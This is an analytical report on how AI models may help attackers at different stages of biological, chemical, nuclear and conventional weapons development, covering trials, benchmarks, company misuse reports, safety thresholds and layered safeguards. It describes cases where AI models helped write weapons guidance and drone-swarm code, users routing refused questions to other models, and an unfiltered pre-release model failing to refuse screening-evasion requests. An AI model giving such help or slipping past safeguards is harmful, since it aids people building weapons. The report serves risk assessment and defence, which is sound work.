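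Novices also do much better on these tests with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI scored 27.7% on the virology test, above the usual expert score, while those with only the internet scored 5.1%. Across all the tests in the study, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure is 4.16, reported with a confidence interval for an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is smaller, about 3.4, and is fairer to compare with Active Site's 1.42. On either measure, AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with lab work.

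One likely reason is that a virologist wrote each question. The question already gives the relevant details in the right technical terms, so the hardest part of troubleshooting may be done before the test begins. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, describe them, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then physically fix the problem.

Newer tests have similar limits. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to check plans for assembling DNA, but the simulator can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling, and the test doesn't measure whether a model's plans improve laboratory results. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about current models. Recent gains have been concentrated in the hard questions that are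 still informative, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. The rising scores are therefore a reason to repeat the laboratory trials, but they can't replace those trials.

### Robots and remote laboratories

Automation could make manual skill less important. If a robot moves the liquids, the operator needs to give it correct instructions, which AI models are good at writing. Remote laboratories reduce the need for manual skill further, because customers send instructions over the internet and never touch the equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) includes biology questions in its test of hazardous knowledge partly for this reason. It doubts that shortages of equipment and materials will remain a barrier as automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories spread.

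A robot that helps with the physical work could greatly increase AI's contribution. In the earlier example of written help, AI made it certain that the actor had the right information. This raised the chance of passing a physical stage only from 2.5% to 5%, because the actor still had just a 5% chance of carrying out the work. If a robot first raises that chance to 50%, the same AI help raises the chance of passing from 25% to 50%. AI doubles the chance of passing in both cases, but it adds ten times as many successes with the robot.

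There is some evidence that AI can help make chemicals and materials, but it is limited so far. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes ChemCrow, which connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses in a workflow designed by experts. Another system, A-Lab, combined robots and machine learning to make inorganic materials. In January 2026 its creators corrected their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked.

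General-purpose laboratory robots are at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, relied mostly on simulation and tried only four bench tasks on a real robot arm. Its developers acknowledge a substantial gap between those results and a system anyone would trust with a real experiment, where equipment drifts, samples get contaminated and unexpected problems arise. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment with a standard laboratory robot in which a human assistant gave the AI model the kit's instructions, the positions of the supplies and live photographs of the robot.

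Weapons developers also have to decide which experiment to do next. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models design their own experiments in simulated laboratories, using mostly real laboratory data. The strongest model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the leading models, made one experimental error more than any other: it accepted an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. This weakness would matter more to someone developing a new agent than to someone repeating a known procedure. Companies have started to test such skills before they release a model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results.

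A remote laboratory also adds an obstacle to misuse, because its operator can ask who the customer is, read the instructions and refuse the work. Someone using a private laboratory doesn't face these checks. Whether outsourcing makes misuse easier therefore depends on the operator's checks as well as on what the robots can do.

### Checks on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can apply a similar check, called DNA synthesis screening, at the acquisition stage. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and verify the customer's identity. Staff review any order that raises concern and can refuse or report it.

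Screening orders is useful partly because it doesn't rely on the attacker's ignorance. A novice with excellent advice from an AI model may still need someone else to fill the order. If, for illustration, checks stopped 80% of malicious orders, any pathway that depended on such an order would be a fifth as likely to be completed, which would cancel out a fivefold uplift from AI at the other stages. A control on materials can therefore become more valuable as information gets easier to find.

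Participants in Active Site's trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, so the trial didn't measure whether they could buy what they needed, find premises or explain themselves to a supplier. Its completion rates are therefore higher than a novice starting from nothing would achieve.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which has to be deterred instead. The analysts propose nine layers of defence to cover both kinds of attacker.

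### Why the last stages have almost no tests

Public evidence about AI and physical work covers no stage after production. AI models have answered written test questions about formulation and release well since 2025, but no public trial like Active Site's has covered either stage.

The main reasons are danger and secrecy. Participants in a trial of production can make a harmless virus and learn skills that thousands of students learn every year. Practising the later stages would teach people skills with far fewer peaceful uses, and publishing the results could show an attacker where to focus. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that testing is often prohibited because the weapons are so dangerous, and that key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks and AI safety assessments stays confidential. Governments may therefore know more than the public literature shows,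 though outsiders can't tell how much more.

This makes any estimate of AI's total effect incomplete. Suppose, based on Active Site's central estimate, that AI makes success at production 1.42 times as likely. The whole pathway also becomes 1.42 times as likely to succeed if AI has no effect on formulation, weaponization or dissemination, but about 11 times as likely if AI doubles the chance of success at each of those three stages. No public experiment shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

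The chance of passing the late stages without AI is just as uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the estimated number of successful attacks varies fiftyfold even before accounting for AI. Aum's experience suggests that these stages are hard, but one group's failures are too little evidence to estimate the chance precisely.

An analyst can make a useful claim about production alone. For example, experiments can support or refute the claim that AI makes a novice somewhat more likely to produce an agent. Estimating the risk of an attack also requires assumptions about the later stages, which the analyst should state. Leaving those stages out of the calculation amounts to assuming that everyone completes them. Applying the uplift from production to those stages is also a mistake, because they require different skills.

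### Chemical and nuclear weapons

None of the trials above involved chemical weapons. The 2025 safety report found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to both chemical and biological weapons, for novices and experts alike. Written advice may be more useful in chemistry, because trained chemists can work from a recipe, as Danzig pointed out, Breivik taught himself from text, and some of the best-known automated laboratories do chemistry. But if instructions already work well without AI, an attacker with the internet may have less to gain from a chatbot. The attacker would also still face controls on precursor chemicals and the engineering needed to turn a chemical into a weapon. Only experiments with harmless chemicals could show how these effects balance.

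The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which AI advice can't provide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that people came to think of biological weapons as easy partly because they assumed, as with nuclear weapons, that getting the material is most of the difficulty. Using a trial of novices growing cells to judge nuclear risk would be the reverse mistake. A small group with no source of material gains almost nothing from better advice on the later stages, since its chance of success is close to zero with or without AI. A state that can build its own enrichment plant might gain more, because AI could help its engineers design, calculate and run equipment.

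## At which stages have real users turned to AI?

In the biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), scientists used AI mostly before production, for grant applications, study plans, data analysis and the design of molecules on a computer. People developing conventional weapons used it at later stages, up to testing real hardware. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

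### Five biological research projects

Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The evidence covers five cases, all involving working scientists who used Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

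| Subject | Help sought from Claude | Nearest stage | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application, later editing of research outputs | Planning | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
| Bird flu | Study design, data analysis, interpreting results, editing | Planning and design | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Planning | None |
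| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Computational design | Little |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Computational redesign, quarterly progress reports | Computational design | Little |

None of these requests concerned formulation, weaponization or dissemination. The venom and toxin projects fit the design stage in Shanghai AI Lab's scheme, while Batalis would count nearly everything in the table as planning. Grant writing was the main thing the user wanted in two of the five cases, but it is harder to place because none of the eight schemes compared earlier has a stage for raising money.

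The amount of help varied widely. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though its judgment fits those older models' poor results in biology tests. The orthopoxvirus application took about an hour with Opus 5, a much stronger model, which supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans.

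### Early requests from advanced laboratories

A request about an early stage can come from a project that is further along. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities. Labels in the bird flu researcher's data suggested that the group already had samples of the virus, and Anthropic treats the case as evidence of an active laboratory programme, although it also calls the research plan very early. In the chikungunya case, the user came back with research outputs to edit, so Anthropic inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

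These scientists therefore already had access to materials and years of laboratory training, the lack of which stops most novices. Help with planning could be worth more to them than to a beginner because they can carry out a good plan, or less because they could have written most of it themselves.

The cases also differ from the threat that many experts consider most serious. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They thought the chief danger was a lower barrier for less skilled actors and states. None of the five published cases involves a novice, but that is weak evidence against the experts' view. Even if the five were a random sample, finding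 no novices would be compatible with novices making up as much as 45% of such users.

### Weapons programme or ordinary science?

People disagreed sharply about these five cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's own conclusions were much more cautious. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, although he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

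Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody can tell from these cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about each scientist's publications, the institution's funding and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Military laboratories also study diseases to protect their own troops.

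The users' efforts to hide who they were don't settle whether they were working for a weapons programme either. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but an ordinary scientist in a blocked country also has to hide to use Claude. The researcher who redesigned toxins also told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. This is more suspicious because a regional block can't explain it, though a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished results.

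Asking scientists what their work is for might not reveal a weapons programme, because they may not know they are part of one. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, believed their work was basic or defensive.

In a 30-day sweep of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips overstates this finding in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* by describing all 35 as potentially concerning.

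### Conventional weapons and the engineer's V

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. To show how far the users had got, it used stage models from engineering and military planning, which differ from the chains used for biology.

The systems engineering V is a diagram of a development project. Engineers work down the left side, breaking the requirements for a whole system into requirements for its parts. They build the parts or write the code at the bottom, then work up the right side, putting the parts together and testing them. Each level of testing checks the requirements at the same height on the left. When a test fails, the engineers know which earlier decisions to look at again, so the V allows for the loops back to earlier stages that a simple chain leaves out.

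Technology readiness levels, a scale that began at NASA, measure how mature a technology is. Level 1 means that scientists have observed a basic principle, and level 9 means that the system has worked in actual use. The numbers are ranks, so they shouldn't be averaged. If three parts of a weapon are at level 7 and a fourth, essential part is at level 3, the average is 6, but the weapon can't work until the fourth part matures.

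One user in China, working near the top left of the V, used Claude to draft a proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for a system to intercept torpedoes. After each draft, the user had Claude act as a hostile reviewer. Like the grant applications, these are documents that a large organisation requires before it funds a project.

A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. The team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

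Another user in China built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic compared this work with the joint targeting cycle, a repeating US military procedure for setting a commander's objectives, choosing targets, assigning forces and assessing the results. The cycle describes how to use existing weapons. In the generic chain, it would cover the choice of target at the beginning and delivery at the end. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* mentions a similar use, in which an Iran-linked user had Claude turn public data into targeting recommendations against US naval forces.

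The users in these cases were probably able to use AI at later stages because software is part of the weapon. Claude can write guidance code and test it in a simulation, but it can't grow a virus. The users also had the hardware already and knew how to work with it.

### The rocket that failed

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, which was one of the cell's three weapons programmes. Volz and McPhillips take the cell to be part of the Houthi movement, though Anthropic does not name the movement. The cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them separate jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

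The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members went back to Claude to ask why. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo after its botulinum spraying, they may have had flight data to examine. Their work went from the last stages of development back to design on the same day. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

If each test has a chance p of success, a team needs 1/p tests on average. If p is 0.25 and each round of redesign and testing takes eight weeks, the expected time is 32 weeks. If AI cuts each round to six weeks, the expected time falls to 24 weeks, and if it also explains failures well enough to raise p to 0.4, the expected time falls to 15 weeks. But if bad advice from AI lowered p to 0.15, the project would take 40 weeks even with six-week rounds, which is longer than without AI.

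### Purchases that look ordinary

One of the Russian cases concerned acquisition. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and prepare tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to detect because each request looked like the routine ones that thousands of companies send every day.

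Evasion is easier to detect from several requests than from one. Suppose someone evading export controls is only 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary buyer to make a typical request, and one buyer in 1,000 is evading them. A single request raises the chance that the buyer is an evader from 0.1% to 0.15%. Ten independent requests raise it to about 5.5%, because 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. That would justify a closer look but not an accusation. The Moscow buyer was easier to identify than most because they also had Claude write briefings that openly discussed evading European trade controls.

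A safety test that scores one prompt at a time would miss this kind of help, as would a company that kept no record of its users' earlier requests.

### Hundreds of questions about poison

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons around the summer of 2025. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and the instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow.

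These questions were about making something, so they were closer to production than the grant applications. But they don't show that anyone tried to make it. Some of the people asking may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and the published accounts don't show whether any of them obtained materials.

OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, which it had no legal duty to do, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The company told the Journal that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger. It has since reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the referrals concerned weapons or which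 stage those users had reached.

### Work the companies never see

An AI company sees only the part of a project that passes through its own models, so several companies might each reasonably consider their part harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people may use different models at different points in an operation. In the chikungunya case, some of the questions that Claude refused went to another company's model, and Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which one or whether it answered. The Chinese user who wrote the jamming software also ran a model on a private network. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked offline, so banning its accounts did not remove them.

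The early-stage pattern could reflect what Claude will answer as much as what weapons developers need, because safeguards also affect which stages appear in the record. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Users who expect a refusal may take those questions elsewhere and ask Claude for help only with the grant application. The filters allow most venom and toxin work by design, since the same research could lead to painkillers. This is partly why Anthropic wants to reserve Claude's strongest biology abilities for vetted users.

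Anthropic's cases include only users it detected. It found no biological or conventional weapons cases on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may have kept such users away, or the users may have been better at avoiding detection.

Outsiders also have to take the company's word for what it found. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that journalists were repeating claims nobody could verify. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It therefore had an interest in appearing both powerful and responsible. That is a reason for caution, but Anthropic's report also contains unflattering admissions, such as that it failed to keep the people behind the chikungunya platform off its service for more than a few days.

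### Evidence from outside the companies

Interviews can reveal AI use at stages that don't appear in chat records. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, spoke to 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using several companies' chatbots for help with weapons, planning and security, and for reviewing missions afterwards. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the group had specialised AI units and internal training.

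Unlike the five biological cases, these accounts cover delivery and its aftermath. But they concern guns, explosives and vehicles, and they rely on the memories of people who have left the group. They also don't establish uplift. Pearl mentions a report that fighters asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and says a good book would probably have helped them just as much.

Police inquiries add a few cases that ended in an attack. ASIS, an association of security professionals, cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives, and a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. Investigators could connect the conversations to what happened next, which an AI company can rarely do. But investigators usually start from an attack, so they find few people who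 asked similar questions and did nothing.

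## How do stage models shape AI thresholds and safeguards?

AI companies use stage models to set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The thresholds cover different stages. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers making them, while Anthropic's also covers using them. Google's depends on the expected harm from a whole attack.

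### Create, obtain, deploy

The current thresholds are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it is still the foundation of its approach.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help achieves | Compared with |
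|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Everything from design to dissemination, without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
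| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or an AI system engineering a biological one by itself | Not stated |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, tracked level | The same actors | A material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

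Anthropic's phrase "create/obtain and deploy" means that an actor must be able to make the weapon or get it some other way, and must also be able to use it. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making an agent and a 10% chance of then deploying it, and AI raises the chance of making it to 10%. This help with creation counts towards OpenAI's High threshold. It isn't enough under a strict reading of Anthropic's wording, which requires help with deployment too, but it is enough under a looser reading, because the chance of completing both steps rose tenfold.

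In the reverse case, someone already has an agent and gets help only with releasing it. Anthropic's wording covers this person because they have obtained a weapon and want to deploy it. OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly cover them, although the company's tests include questions about release.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The old version applied to models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic had admitted that "many models already" met this test, read literally. The new version applies to models that can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit, and it covers harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It therefore sets a higher bar for the model's capability but a lower one for the weapon's harm. It also names design,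 verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination as stages. It does not list acquisition and production, though the phrase "end-to-end" presumably includes them.

Google's two levels are the only thresholds in the table that formally cover nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI treats these weapons as a subject for research, to be done with the US government because some of the information is classified. It also prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. That possibility is a reason to test biology first, but it doesn't justify treating a biology score as a measure of chemical risk.

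The companies have reached different conclusions. Anthropic has treated its lower threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent that July, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Both did so as a precaution. A year later, Google's Helen King said that the company had not reached its critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Google may have weaker evidence of uplift, but its threshold is also harder to meet, since a model has to add expected harm on a severe scale.

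None of the definitions specifies a number of people. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the 20 million people with science degrees in Righetti's count, that would be either 2,000 people or all 20 million. Another outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked level but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

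OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, but at Critical it must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It has reached the Critical threshold only in cyber security, with a model called Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as needing stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) now has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological ability.

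Google allows itself to consider competitors, so it may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model is as capable and less protected. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Anthropic faces the same problem and has responded by separating what it promises to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

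### A common threshold for cyber, but not for biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to translate the companies' wording into a minimum that outsiders could check. For each kind of attack it calculates

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

with and without AI, and takes the difference. It then multiplies the result by an exposure factor, which depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

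The paper's cyber calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Public access to a model that can carry out a whole intrusion would add about $68 billion. The paper compares this with a $1 billion figure from SB-53, a California AI safety law. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, vetting and monitoring would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

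The comparison is loose because the $1 billion in the law refers to one incident, while the $68 billion is the yearly total of many crimes, most of them small. The attack volumes and exposure factors are also assumptions. Defenders would have AI too, but even if they cancelled out all the extra harm from common crimes such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. The paper's conclusion that public access exceeds the threshold is therefore fairly robust, given its other assumptions, but its conclusion that vetted access might be acceptable is not.

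The proposed minimum, or "floor", is much simpler than this calculation. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network at least once within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, so both would have crossed the floor. In practice, GPT-5.5 triggered OpenAI's cyber safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The rule would also need to fix the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

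For biology, the main scenario at the lower threshold is a novice using a known agent and a published protocol. The paper estimates the chance of success with its six-stage kill chain. Four stages are plain AND-gates, so failing at any of them ends the plot. Acquisition and delivery are also necessary, but each contains an OR-gate because an attacker may have several routes through it. If each of these two stages has two independent routes with a 30% chance of success apiece, the attacker has a 51% chance of passing each stage. An analyst who modelled only one route per stage would underestimate the plot's overall chance of success almost threefold.

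The next step is to find indicators, meaning test results that could stand in for the chance of success at each stage.

| Stage | Main barrier | Gate | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Ideation | Information | AND | Long written questions (saturated), questions on published protocols |
| 2 Acquisition | Materials and screening | OR | OpenAI's tests of AI agents with biological tools (method unpublished), questions on published protocols |
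| 3 Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | AND | Virology troubleshooting, both sets of protocol questions, sequence design |
| 4 Formulation | Tacit knowledge | AND | Questions on unpublished protocols |
| 5 Delivery | Physical and operational | OR | None of its own |
| 6 Evasion | Institutions | AND | None |

Anthropic's trials with expert participants come closest to covering the first five stages together, but no other company runs them and nobody has independently replicated them. A good indicator would have to cover the whole chain, still distinguish between strong models, and be accepted beyond one company. The simulated network attack meets all three criteria, but no biological test does.

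Better tests would solve only part of the problem, because biology lacks the record of attacks that cyber security has. Nobody has observed how often a full chain succeeds, and casualty numbers are hypothetical, so nobody can check experts' estimates against real events. The paper concludes that nobody can yet defend a biological floor.

The paper describes a possible floor. Experts would estimate AI's uplift at each stage, along with their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates thousands of times. For the floor to apply, the 90th percentile of the results would have to exceed a set ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of success. A one-in-ten chance of a doubling would meet this condition. The uplift would also have to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery, which the paper considers the bottlenecks.

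This last condition is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. The paper argues that gains at ideation and enhancement leave the overall chance unchanged because models already score well on the tests for those stages. But a model's high score doesn't mean that a novice using it is certain to pass the stage. If AI raised a novice's chance at ideation from 50% to 100%, the chance of completing the whole chain would double, however hard delivery was. The increase might be tiny in absolute terms, but it should still count under a floor based on a ratio.

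### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

Righetti gives the numbers that the biological floor lacks, but only for a scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group tries to start an epidemic. He asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. AI would cross the first if a randomised trial found that it enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would cross the second if it helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts considered satisfactory.

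His model multiplies six quantities. This table shows three of them, with arrows where AI changes the estimate.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with science degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

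The other three are the share of attackers the authorities stop, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of deaths if it does (2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million). AI doesn't change any of these in the model.

An elevenfold rise in ability and a doubling of attempts multiply the risk from people with science degrees by 22, while the risk from those with PhDs only doubles. Overall, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

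Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year with AI, and 146 to 35,000 without it. Much of the uncertainty concerns quantities that are the same in both cases, such as how many people an epidemic would kill, so the ratio between the cases is less uncertain than either total. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

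Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median was also 2,000 deaths without AI, but 8,000 with it. This gives some support to Righetti's figures, though the reviewers had seen his analysis and may have kept their estimates close to his. Google DeepMind makes similar estimates for its own scenarios. It calls them highly uncertain and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

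The method's main advantage is that an experiment can test whether AI has reached the first threshold. In Active Site's trial, novices with AI finished the core tasks no more often than those without it. By a rough calculation, the margin of error allows for a gain of up to about 6 percentage points, so the mid-2025 models in that trial probably fell short of the 10-point threshold, though current models might reach it.

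Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It would also move the risk into a more worrying category under schemes such as the UK's National Risk Register. But the 12,000 is an average. Such an epidemic would happen in about one year in 100, and it might kill millions. A company therefore has to decide whether its threshold applies to the average number of deaths per year or to the number of deaths in a single epidemic.

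California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act set a much lower bar than OpenAI's level for severe harm. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, regardless of which stage the AI helped with. OpenAI and Anthropic both address their legal duties in separate documents. Righetti also cites NIST, the US standards agency, on using numerical risk assessment in decisions about AI development.

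### One bottleneck or many layers?

Governments and companies also have to decide at which stages to act. Batalis assigned policies to every step of her chain, and the policy analysis with nine layers of defence takes the same approach. Governments and companies could instead find the bottleneck and concentrate safeguards there, which would cost less and disrupt fewer people.

Guarding a single step works if every pathway passes through it. If a check stops 90% of the attackers who face it, but 30% of all attackers can take another route, it stops 63% overall. Three independent checks at different stages, each stopping only half of the attackers who reach it, would together stop 87.5%. Acquisition is an obvious place for a strong check, but attackers can go about it in several ways. The bottleneck also differs between actors, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* predicts that automation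 will erode some of the physical barriers. A defence built around today's bottleneck could therefore be in the wrong place within a few years.

Layers also have to be independent to be worth adding, and many of an AI company's are not. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy includes a 2024 plan with four layers: control over who gets access, filters that act during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the filters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers from research through to public release. These layers follow the stages of the AI model's life, while Batalis's follow the attacker's steps. If four layers each missed 20% of dangerous requests independently, only 0.16% would get through. But an attacker who uses another company's model avoids all four, so if 5% of attackers do that, at least 5% still get help.

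Layers inside a company still help against mistakes. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that every version with the full safeguards refused throughout, and that OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused even without the filters. The model's own refusals had become much weaker, but the filters would have protected users while OpenAI repaired the model. A test of the full system alone would have missed the fault, so outsiders should examine layers one at a time.

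The best way to use a stage model when designing safeguards is probably to put a strong check where most pathways meet and weaker ones before and after it. Early measures can stop a plot before anyone has an agent. Later ones, such as epidemic preparedness, also help against attackers who never used AI and against natural outbreaks.

### The cost to ordinary research

Early stages are the hardest to block without harming legitimate work, because a student, a vaccine developer and an attacker may all ask the same question. Suppose one biology user in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious users but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It blocks about 1,100 legitimate users for every attacker it catches. At later stages, fewer people have an innocent reason to ask, so a filter can be stricter with less harm to legitimate work.

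Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons sharpens this conflict. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its strongest protections to a wider set of uses. Work on new agents begins with design, and much useful research also takes place at that stage.

Trusted-access programmes are meant to reduce how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. A company checks who the users are and what they want to do, then relaxes some of its filters for them. The criteria in Anthropic's 2024 plan were the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a model tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics. Google is giving more researchers, governments and biosecurity groups access to its models, and Axios reports that it classes these deployments as low-risk restricted releases. Under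 its framework, Google can skip the usual capability assessment for such a release if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk, even when the model has reached the critical level.

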